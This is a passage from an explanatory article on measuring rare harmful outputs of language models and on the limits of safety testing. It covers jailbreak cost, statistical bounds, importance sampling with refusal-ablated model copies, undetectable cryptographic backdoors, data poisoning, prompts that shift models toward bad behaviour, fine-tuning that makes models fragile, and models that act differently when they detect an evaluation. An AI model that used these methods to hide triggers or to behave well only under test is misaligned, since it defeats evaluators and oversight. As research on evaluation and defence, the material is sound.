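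OpenAI makes a related argument about cyberattacks. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required would grow rapidly if the attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one. OpenAI doesn't calculate a probability, but if each of 50 exchanges had a 90% chance of getting through and one block ended the attempt, only about 0.5% of attempts would finish. A universal jailbreak that works for the whole task removes most of this protection, and the UK AI Security Institute found some of these.

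A safety case for one model also has to account for what attackers will do when that model refuses them. In the example, 190 of the 200 people fail to get help from the better system. If a similarly capable model from another company costs $58 to jailbreak, many of them can switch to it, and the number of attacks may hardly fall.

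## Estimating rare harmful responses from limited tests

If a model answers a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests will happen about a thousand times daily. A developer who tests the model on 10,000 requests will almost certainly see none. After a run of safe answers, a tester can calculate a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, and several newer methods try to estimate rates too low to observe directly. All of these methods depend on which inputs the tester samples, so they are much less useful against attackers.

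### What zero failures means

Suppose that every test has the same chance *p* of producing a harmful response, and that the tests are independent. The chance of *n* safe responses in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper about small medical trials, derives an upper limit on *p* from this expression. For 95% confidence, it is the value at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

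(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With any higher failure rate, a test run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

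| Safe responses in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Harmful responses this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, because 3/n is a ceiling and not an estimate.

Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent tests of how a model responds to different prompts. A tester who runs 100 prompts 100 times each may collect 10,000 safe answers but has tried only 100 prompts. If 2% of all prompts produced a harmful response every time, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 13% of the time. For failures that depend on the prompt, repeating the same 100 prompts therefore does not lower the upper limit on the failure rate below 3/100, or 3%.

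The test prompts must also match the mix of prompts the model will later receive. OpenAI tries to do this by sampling real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) truncated conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The forecasts hold only for the traffic sampled, so they can be wrong if people start using the new model differently.

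Finally, the 3/n limit assumes that every failure is noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In tests of language models, noticing failures depends on the judge. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, and a judge with that miss rate raises the limit to about 3.9/n.

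### Forecasting from near misses

Recording each answer only as safe or harmful discards information about how likely the prompt was to produce a harmful answer. A prompt with a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing one usually gets the same record as a prompt with a 1-in-a-billion chance. This chance is the prompt's elicitation probability, written p(x) below.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. Their method has four steps:

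1. Measure p(x) for each prompt in a small random sample, such as 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p(x)), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of its rarity. A score that one prompt in *n* reaches has rarity *n*.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts and convert the scores back to probabilities.

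In the example below, the sample shows that the riskiest 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The other rows are forecasts.

| Prompts | Elicitation probability reached | −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | About 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | About 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

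The negative logarithm shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and extending the straight line assumes that this continues. Among 100,000 prompts, the top 0.001% is a single prompt. Someone who sent it 60 times would have a nearly two-in-three chance of getting a harmful answer. Yet a test of the original 1,000 prompts, with one answer each, would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

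Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values in samples from many different distributions tend toward one of three types of distribution, and the line is straight for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but they still had to check this assumption against data.

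The researchers tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A helpful-only version of Claude wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-prompt risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

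The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. One reason for such large errors is that the line is based on only ten prompts. In the example, if the top 0.1% had reached 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would have been about 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

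Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence that contained the forbidden information. This takes little compute, because the tester can multiply token probabilities without generating any answers, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword that indicated the forbidden information. The forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true worst-prompt risk. However, that test extended only to 10,000 prompts, and no test forecast beyond 1,000 times the sample size. Forecasting from a few thousand prompts to billions would require a much larger extrapolation.

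Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is run once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because small chances add up over many prompts as they do over repeated attempts.

### Sampling from an unsafe version

Forecasting works better if the tester can accurately measure small probabilities of eliciting a harmful answer, and these are often above zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

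Some of the increase may also come from judge errors, which add up over so many repeats, though the low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge rarely flags plain refusals.

Running every request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They made a version of the model that gives harmful answers often, sampled from that version, and then corrected for how much more often it gives them. For *k* sampled answers, the estimate is:

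estimate = (1/k) Σ h(y) × p(y)/q(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if the judge considers answer *y* harmful and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(y) is the unsafe version's. Suppose the original model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer and the unsafe version has a 50% chance. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, each one counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate is 250/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had taken the 500 samples from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

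The correction makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many repetitions. The unsafe version produces answer *y* with probability q(y), and each occurrence counts for p(y)/q(y). Multiplying the two gives p(y), so *q* cancels out. The only requirement is that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 risk consists of two kinds of harmful answer, with the second making up 80% of it. The unsafe version gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 10,000 answers. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about a fifth of the true risk. In most of the remaining cases, one such answer will appear, and its much larger weight will make the estimate about 16 times too high. The estimate is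 correct on average, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably underestimate the risk.

The unsafe version should therefore resemble the original as closely as possible while still failing often. Angell and colleagues compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then removed part of it from the activations. They also blended the modified model's probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They could then estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. But they checked the method against direct tests of 10,000 answers, which would contain only one harmful answer on average at that rate, so the check is weakest for the rare failures the method is most useful for.

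Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They made the second version by retraining the model's weights to favour the event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. To check their estimates, they used events whose probability they could calculate precisely from the model's token probabilities, such as a particular token appearing in the output. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% by direct sampling would take around 100 billion runs. On GPT-2 Small, 128 samples from the retrained version were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16, on average, for events rarer than one in 10 million. This is strong evidence that the sampling method works on small models, but a token is much easier to recognise than a harmful answer.

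Other methods work without a second model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that borrows from statistical physics, describes one that alters sampled answers and favours those with higher scores. When Yang and colleagues tried this method, it found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically move the testing budget to partial answers that look likely to become harmful. Methods of this type generally split such an answer into several copies and divide its weight among them, so that the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate.

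Estimates can also be too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers failures that occur on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. It reports that extreme activation values can distort estimates, mostly upwards. Auditors may waste time because of an overestimate, or miss a real danger because of an underestimate.

### Estimating rare behaviour from prompts and answers

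Commercial developers seldom give outsiders the weights that importance sampling requires. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method for testers who can only send prompts and read answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. One of their tests estimated how often random prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate at least 6,000 tokens:

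| Stage | New prompts tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | The longest 10% of answers have at least 492 tokens |
| 2 | 900 | The longest 10% have at least 1,022 |
| 3 | 900 | The longest 10% have at least 2,243 |
| 4 | 900 | About 23% reach 6,000 |

After each stage, the software makes random changes to the prompts behind the longest 10% of answers. It keeps a changed prompt only if the new answer is also long enough, and controls the changes so that the prompts still follow the original distribution within that group. The estimated chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 1 in 4,300. The test took 3,700 queries, in which direct sampling would have found fewer than one such answer on average. Each of the tests took between 200 and 3,700 queries.

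Eshra and colleagues tested the method only on overlong and repetitive answers, not harmful ones. To use it for harmful responses, a tester would need a judge that scores partial progress, as the judge in the bakery example did, and at least a few first-stage answers that score above zero.

The prompts are also very different from users' messages. The software uses another model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, and safety filters blocked 73% of these strings when Claude received them. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates for deployed products.

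### Guaranteed lower bounds

All the estimates so far can be wrong through bad luck. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt, and this limit cannot exceed the true probability. They search a tree of possible answers in which each branch is a choice of next token, and they assume that once an answer is harmful, nothing written afterwards can make it harmless. Suppose a model generates a certain first token with probability 0.01, then a second with probability 0.1 and a third with probability 0.05, and the answer is already harmful at that point. The probability of a harmful answer is then at least 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. Every other harmful branch the search finds raises this limit.

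The tree is too large to explore fully, so the software uses activations to choose branches that seem likely to lead to harm. Poor choices make the lower limit less informative but not false, because unexplored branches can only add to the total.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. At temperature 1, after the software generated about 1,000 tokens, the lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer was about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful answers, which put the chance between 0 and 5.2%. The upper limit is therefore more than 100,000 times the lower one. For Phi-4 at a low temperature, the lower limit was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which is correct but of no practical use. Each experiment covered several temperatures and search settings and took about an hour on one H100 chip.

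The guarantee also depends on the definition of harm. In this experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so the limit applies to the appearance of those names, not to usable instructions. A lower limit also cannot show that a model is safe. To get an upper limit from the tree, the software would have to find safe branches accounting for nearly all of the probability. In practice, the upper limit still comes from sampling.

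### Access and cost

The methods give different kinds of result, so the costs in this table are not prices for the same product.

| Method | Access needed | Reported or calculated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting safe answers | Prompts and answers | 3 million safe answers for a limit of 1 in a million | Upper limit for the sampled prompts |
| Tail forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | 900 prompts for a forecast to 90,000 | Risk of the worst prompt in a larger sample |
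| Unsafe version (Angell and colleagues) | Weights and activations | 500 answers for a chance near 1 in 10,000 | Estimate for one prompt |
| Retrained version (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | Training, then 128 answers per estimate | Estimate for one prompt |
| Nested stages (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | 200 to 3,700 answers | Estimate for artificial prompts |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and activations | About 1,000 tokens | Guaranteed lower limit for one prompt |

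An outside assessor with only black-box access can count safe answers or use nested stages. They can also use tail forecasting, but without token probabilities it takes many queries, since even 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each require 100,000. The developer could use every method in the table, but the researchers whose methods need weights or activations tested them only on small open-weight models, so the computation needed for a model with trillions of parameters is unknown.

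### Average risk and chosen inputs

Every estimate over a set of prompts is an average in which common prompts count for more. If D(x) is how often prompt *x* occurs, then:

average risk = Σ D(x) p(x)

worst-case risk = the highest p(x) for any prompt

Suppose one prompt in a trillion always produces a harmful answer and no other prompt ever does. The average risk is one in a trillion. If a billion people each sent one random prompt a day, someone would send that prompt about once every three years. But an attacker who found it could get a harmful answer every time.

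Attackers can sometimes find prompts that are riskier than average without a special search. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For a subset of 100 requests, they sent each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B 100 times. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest rewording of each.

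An estimate can still be useful when the mix of prompts changes moderately. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as it was in the test distribution, the average risk in use is at most ten times the tested risk. After 10,000 independent tests with no harmful responses, the upper limit on the risk would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%. This condition fails completely with an attacker, because a suffix found by gradient search may have almost no chance of appearing in a random test, yet appear in every prompt the attacker sends.

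Tail forecasting has the same limitation because the "worst" prompt it predicts is the worst in a random sample, not the worst that exists. Jones and colleagues used prompts that a model wrote to extract dangerous information, but the model did not revise them after a refusal. The researchers note that real attackers may adapt.

A tester can better estimate the risk from an attacker by sampling whole attacks instead of individual prompts. If 30 independent runs of an automated attacker all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 10% on the chance that another run will succeed. This limit applies only to attackers that search in the same way with the same budget. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 rests on similar reasoning. For failures that depend on a secret trigger, there are proofs that some risks cannot be estimated from a model's responses alone.

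## Mathematical limits on testing from the outside

A model that gives harmful answers only when a prompt contains a rare *trigger* will pass any test that leaves the trigger out. Several theorems give exact limits on what testing can detect. How well these limits apply to commercial models depends on the theorems' assumptions, especially about whether someone built the model to defeat the tests.

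### Triggers that are rare in tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a tester who draws prompts at random from a test set and wants to estimate the average harm in deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly in good weather and then sell to someone in a snowy region. The theorem uses four quantities, shown here with invented values:

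| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Share of test prompts that contain the trigger (at most) | 1 in a million |
| δ | Share of prompts in deployment that contain it (at least) | 1 in 100 |
| L | Gap in average harm score between prompts with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| m | Number of tests | 100,000 |

A model that differs from a safe one only on the trigger causes δL more harm on average in deployment, which in the example is 10,000 more harmful answers per million prompts. Each random test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all *m* tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m.

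When that happens, the two models look alike and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of no harm is right about the safe model and wrong by δL about the other. An estimate halfway between is wrong by δL/2 about both. No choice gets the average error below δL/2, so the expected error for at least one of the models is at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava's proof takes a different route that loses a factor of two, which gives the published bound:

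expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If each prompt has probability ε of containing the trigger, the tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε prompts to reduce the probability of missing it entirely to η. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, this is the 3/n rule again, so a one-in-a-million trigger takes about 3 million tests.

| Random tests | Chance that all miss the trigger | Lowest possible expected error | In the example, harmful answers per million prompts |
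|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.23δL | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.092δL | 920 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.012δL | 120 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.00001δL | 0.1 |

After 100,000 safe answers, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 30 per million for the failure rate. That limit is correct for the test prompts, but the rate in deployment is 10,000 per million because the trigger is 10,000 times as common there.

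The theorem assumes that the tester does not know what to look for. A tester who anticipates a particular trigger can test for it. In the worst case, the trigger never appears in tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3 that follows one policy when it detects signs of an evaluation and another when it does not. If every test contains such signs, ε is zero, and the bound stays at δL/4 regardless of the number of tests.

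### Testers who choose their prompts

For testers who choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers, as red-teamers do, Srivastava proves a different bound:

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

The important change is that ε has replaced δ. The proof assigns the trigger at random, so that every prompt has the same chance ε of setting off the bad behaviour and earlier answers give no clue about which prompts will. A clever tester therefore does no better than one who picks prompts at random. But the same random assignment covers users' prompts, so on average only a fraction ε of them contain the trigger. In the example, the lowest possible error falls from 2,300 harmful answers per million to about 0.2. The result therefore does not show that a skilled red team could miss a failure that is common in deployment.

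To restore the large gap, Srivastava needs cryptography. A *trapdoor one-way function* *f* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each prompt has two parts, *x* and π, and the trigger is present when f(π) = x. If each part is *n* bits long, a random pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ε is practically zero. Someone who knows the secret can calculate a matching π for any *x*, so every prompt they send can contain the trigger and δ is 1. For any tester with realistic computing power:

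P(tester correctly tells the safe model from the unsafe one) ≤ 1/2 + negl(n)

Here negl(n) is a number that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of *n* as *n* grows. The tester does essentially no better than a coin flip.

Cryptographers believe that such functions exist but have not proved it. The theorem also requires that the tester cannot compute *f*, since anyone who could, for instance by extracting it from the model's parameters, could pick a π, calculate *x* and have a working trigger. Ordinary users would never type a matching pair by accident, so δ is large only when the prompts come from someone who knows the secret. The theorem therefore covers sabotage rather than poor sampling, which was the problem with the car in the snow.

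Srivastava also argues that white-box analysis escapes these limits. The tester uses a probe that detects the trigger from the model's activations. If the probe flags a share α₁ of inputs with the trigger and correctly passes a share α₀ of those without it, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the average harm to within *r*, with failure probability η, it is enough to have:

m ≥ (18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

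If the probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, and the allowed error is one percentage point at 95% confidence, this comes to 1.2 million samples from deployment and another 1.2 million from tests.

The comparison with black-box testing is unfair, because Srivastava gives deployment samples only to the white-box tester. A black-box tester who had them could run the model on each one and average the harm scores. By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 18,400 samples would be enough, without a probe. Measuring α₁ also requires examples of the trigger, and a tester who had those could find the failure by running the model on them. The proof also has a gap, because it estimates the harm on triggers as if every test sample were informative about them. With ε at one in a million, 1.2 million test prompts would contain about one trigger. Inspection may well help testers, but this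 theorem is weak evidence that it does.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a trigger that someone deliberately builds into a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company could build the program so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval. It could then sell these changes to applicants.

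One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A private key produces signatures, and a public key can check them but not produce them. The backdoored program treats part of every input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every input, the program gives its normal answer. If it is valid, the program gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Write *h* for the original program, *h̃* for the backdoored one and *n* for the length of the key. Then for any efficient algorithm without the private key:

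P(it finds an input x with h̃(x) ≠ h(x)) ≤ negl(n)

This backdoor can be added to any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Even someone who can read the program's code cannot set off the backdoor without the private key, because the code contains only the public key. But that reader might notice the backdoor, because the code includes a signature check that no loan program needs and that Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

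Their other construction hides the backdoor from full inspection as well, but only in much simpler networks. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) spells out what this means: the examiner gets every parameter and all the training data. The network has one hidden layer and computes:

h(x) = sign( Σ w(i) cos(2π(g(i)·x + b(i))) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors g(i) at random and then learns the weights w(i) from data. A dishonest one draws them so that, for a secret vector *k*, each g(i)·k is close to one half, give or take a whole number. Adding *k* to any input then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, and a rejection becomes an approval. For any efficient examiner *D*, which outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor:

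|P(D(h̃) = 1) − P(D(h) = 1)| ≤ negl(n)

Doing better would require solving a high-dimensional lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when choosing the random numbers, so an auditor who checked the code and data would find nothing wrong.

If the cryptographic assumption is right, no practical inspection method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network, however good interpretability becomes. However, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Large language models are very different from these networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that people without the key can efficiently find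 stronger attacks on the backdoored network than those the key provides.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks, with a backdoor that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly detect. The method requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same. This might help someone evade a filter, but it does not make a model write a weapon recipe. Clean networks of this type also have pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, so the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where to find them.

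For language models, the theory is further from practice. One construction hides a backdoor using a general method for making programs unreadable, but that method is far too slow to use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that, in that proof, even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, that no efficient attacker can set off without the key. An examiner with full access to the model might still detect it.

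An undetectable backdoor can sometimes be defeated without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose making several copies of each input, adding different random noise to each copy, and averaging the model's answers. This cancels triggers that depend on small changes to the input. The defender has to know roughly how small the changes are, and too much noise ruins the ordinary answers. For text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning, it is less clear what counts as small. The defender could also insist on supplying the random numbers used in training.

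### What poisoned training data can install

These cryptographic backdoors require control over the parameters or the randomness of training. An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data is much more limited, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker supplies a set *S* of examples labelled as containing the trigger or not, and training on them installs the backdoor. Let *B* be a check of whether the backdoor fires. Then

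h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts whether *x* contains the trigger, and it is as accurate as the backdoor is reliable. Training has therefore learned the attacker's rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for anyone to learn is also too hard to install this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance accuracy when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

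The proof assumes that information about the trigger enters training only through the labels, and that the training inputs resemble those on which the backdoor will later operate. More importantly for testers, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result therefore helps a defender who has already seen the backdoor activate several times, but it does not make the first trigger easier to find.

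### Prompting a behaviour that training has made rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if safety training leaves a bad behaviour any probability at all, some prompt can bring it out. They describe the text a model produces as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Before any prompt, the bad part has weight α. A prompt *s* changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

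odds of the bad part = (α/(1 − α)) × (P₋(s)/P₊(s))

Text that is typical of the bad part therefore makes more such text likely. The theorem assumes that each further sentence from the bad part raises the logarithm of these odds by more than some fixed β on average. If β is 6, a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 400. In the table, the bad part starts with a weight of 1 in 66 million. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama models.

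| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 66 million |
| 1 | 1 to 163,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 400 |
| 3 | Even |
| 4 | 400 to 1 |

On a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1, a prompt can bring the model's average score within τ of the worst that the theorem guarantees for the bad part. The number of sentences needed is at most:

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/τ) + ln 4)

Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad part 1,000 times rarer adds little more than one sentence to the prompt an attacker needs. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds about the same amount. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text, because each refusal shifts the odds back towards the good part.

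The requirement that α be above zero is easy to meet because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the argument depends mostly on β. Safety training can be seen as an attempt to break the assumption about β. If the well-behaved part includes conversations in which a user asks for something terrible and the assistant refuses, a terrible request is likely under both parts and barely changes the odds between them. The theorem also assumes that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt, and it does not cover filters that block the prompt before the model can answer.

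Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable as a stand-in and fed sentences from it to the ordinary chat version. After about three sentences the chat version became disagreeable too, and a prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated β was about five times smaller for a version without safety training, so Wolf and colleagues suspect that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. Their experiments covered agreeableness and hostility to immigration, topics that developers safeguard much less heavily than weapons, so they are weak evidence of how long a prompt would have to be to extract a weapon recipe.

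### The same answers before an update, different answers after it

Even perfect knowledge of a model's answers would not show how it will behave after further training. Consider a network with two parameters that computes w₂w₁x. In copy A both parameters are 1. In copy B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both return *x* for every input, so no black-box test can distinguish them. Now train each copy for one step on a single example, in which the right answer to an input of 1 is 0.9. The training rule changes each parameter in proportion to the other one:

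| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to 1 before the update | 1 | 1 |
| Change in w₁ | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Change in w₂ | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Answer to 1 after the update | 0.98 | 0 |

Copy A has moved slightly towards the right answer, while copy B now returns 0 for every input.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, prove a general version. They replace the last two layers W₁ and W₂ of a network with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where *A* is any invertible matrix. The product W₂A⁻¹AW₁ equals W₂W₁, so every answer stays the same, but the network responds differently to training. For a forbidden answer y₀ to a prompt x₀, there is a choice of *A* such that:

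before the update, f′(x) = f(x) for every x

after one update, f′(x₀) = y₀

The update data can be completely harmless. One network can hide roughly as many forbidden answers as the layer has hidden units. The proof requires the model to make some error on the update data, and it excludes a few special geometric cases. It also assumes the update data and training step size are known in advance, and it changes only the last two layers.

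To try this on language models, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with two goals at once: to refuse harmful requests now, and to comply after one training step on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They then updated the models once and sent them requests from AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions. A judge model marked these shares of the answers as safe:

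| Data used for the single update | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another instruction set | 98.7% | 22.3% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 97.5% | 92.3% | 85.3% |

The hidden behaviour still appeared when the update used other, similar data, but mostly did not after an update on mathematics. When the training steps were a tenth as large, the models were already unsafe before the update and barely changed after it, so the method did not work. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues report that the failure persists through hundreds of further steps. The same method produced models that began to give false answers to trivia questions or to reveal information that earlier training had suppressed.

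These language models do not use the exact construction from the proof, so before the update they may answer some untested prompt differently from a safe model. Bakman and colleagues also had to deliberately train the models to be fragile, and they do not claim that this fragility commonly arises by itself.

A developer can deal with much of this by testing again after every update, because a model that answers more than 90% of harmful requests would fail almost any test. An assessor with white-box access can also try an update on a copy of the model. Neither remedy protects an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it without telling the developer.

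Further training does not reliably remove a hidden fault either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero. Ordinary training then leaves the network unchanged, including any backdoor. The same update can therefore make one model harmful and leave another unchanged, even if the two gave identical answers beforehand.

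### "Some model defeats every test" and "this model does"

The backdoor theorems show that somebody could build a model that defeats every efficient test. Like the worst-case results on finding circuits, they do not show how common the hard cases are. An assessor usually wants to know whether one particular model is such a case. If a hostile company supplied the model, the assessor should take that possibility seriously, because the company could have built it that way deliberately. For a model that a developer trained in the ordinary way, the question is whether training could produce a similar result by accident.

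The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied this question because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and then badly once it detects that training has ended. ARC's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats such a model as if an attacker had planted a backdoor in it. ARC considers a defender who must decide, while the model is running, whether the current input triggers the backdoor. The underlying paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), assumes that the trigger is a random input. It reports that with unlimited computing power this defence is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic computing power, it is easier than learning for some kinds of function, but impossible for those complex enough that their workings can be hidden.

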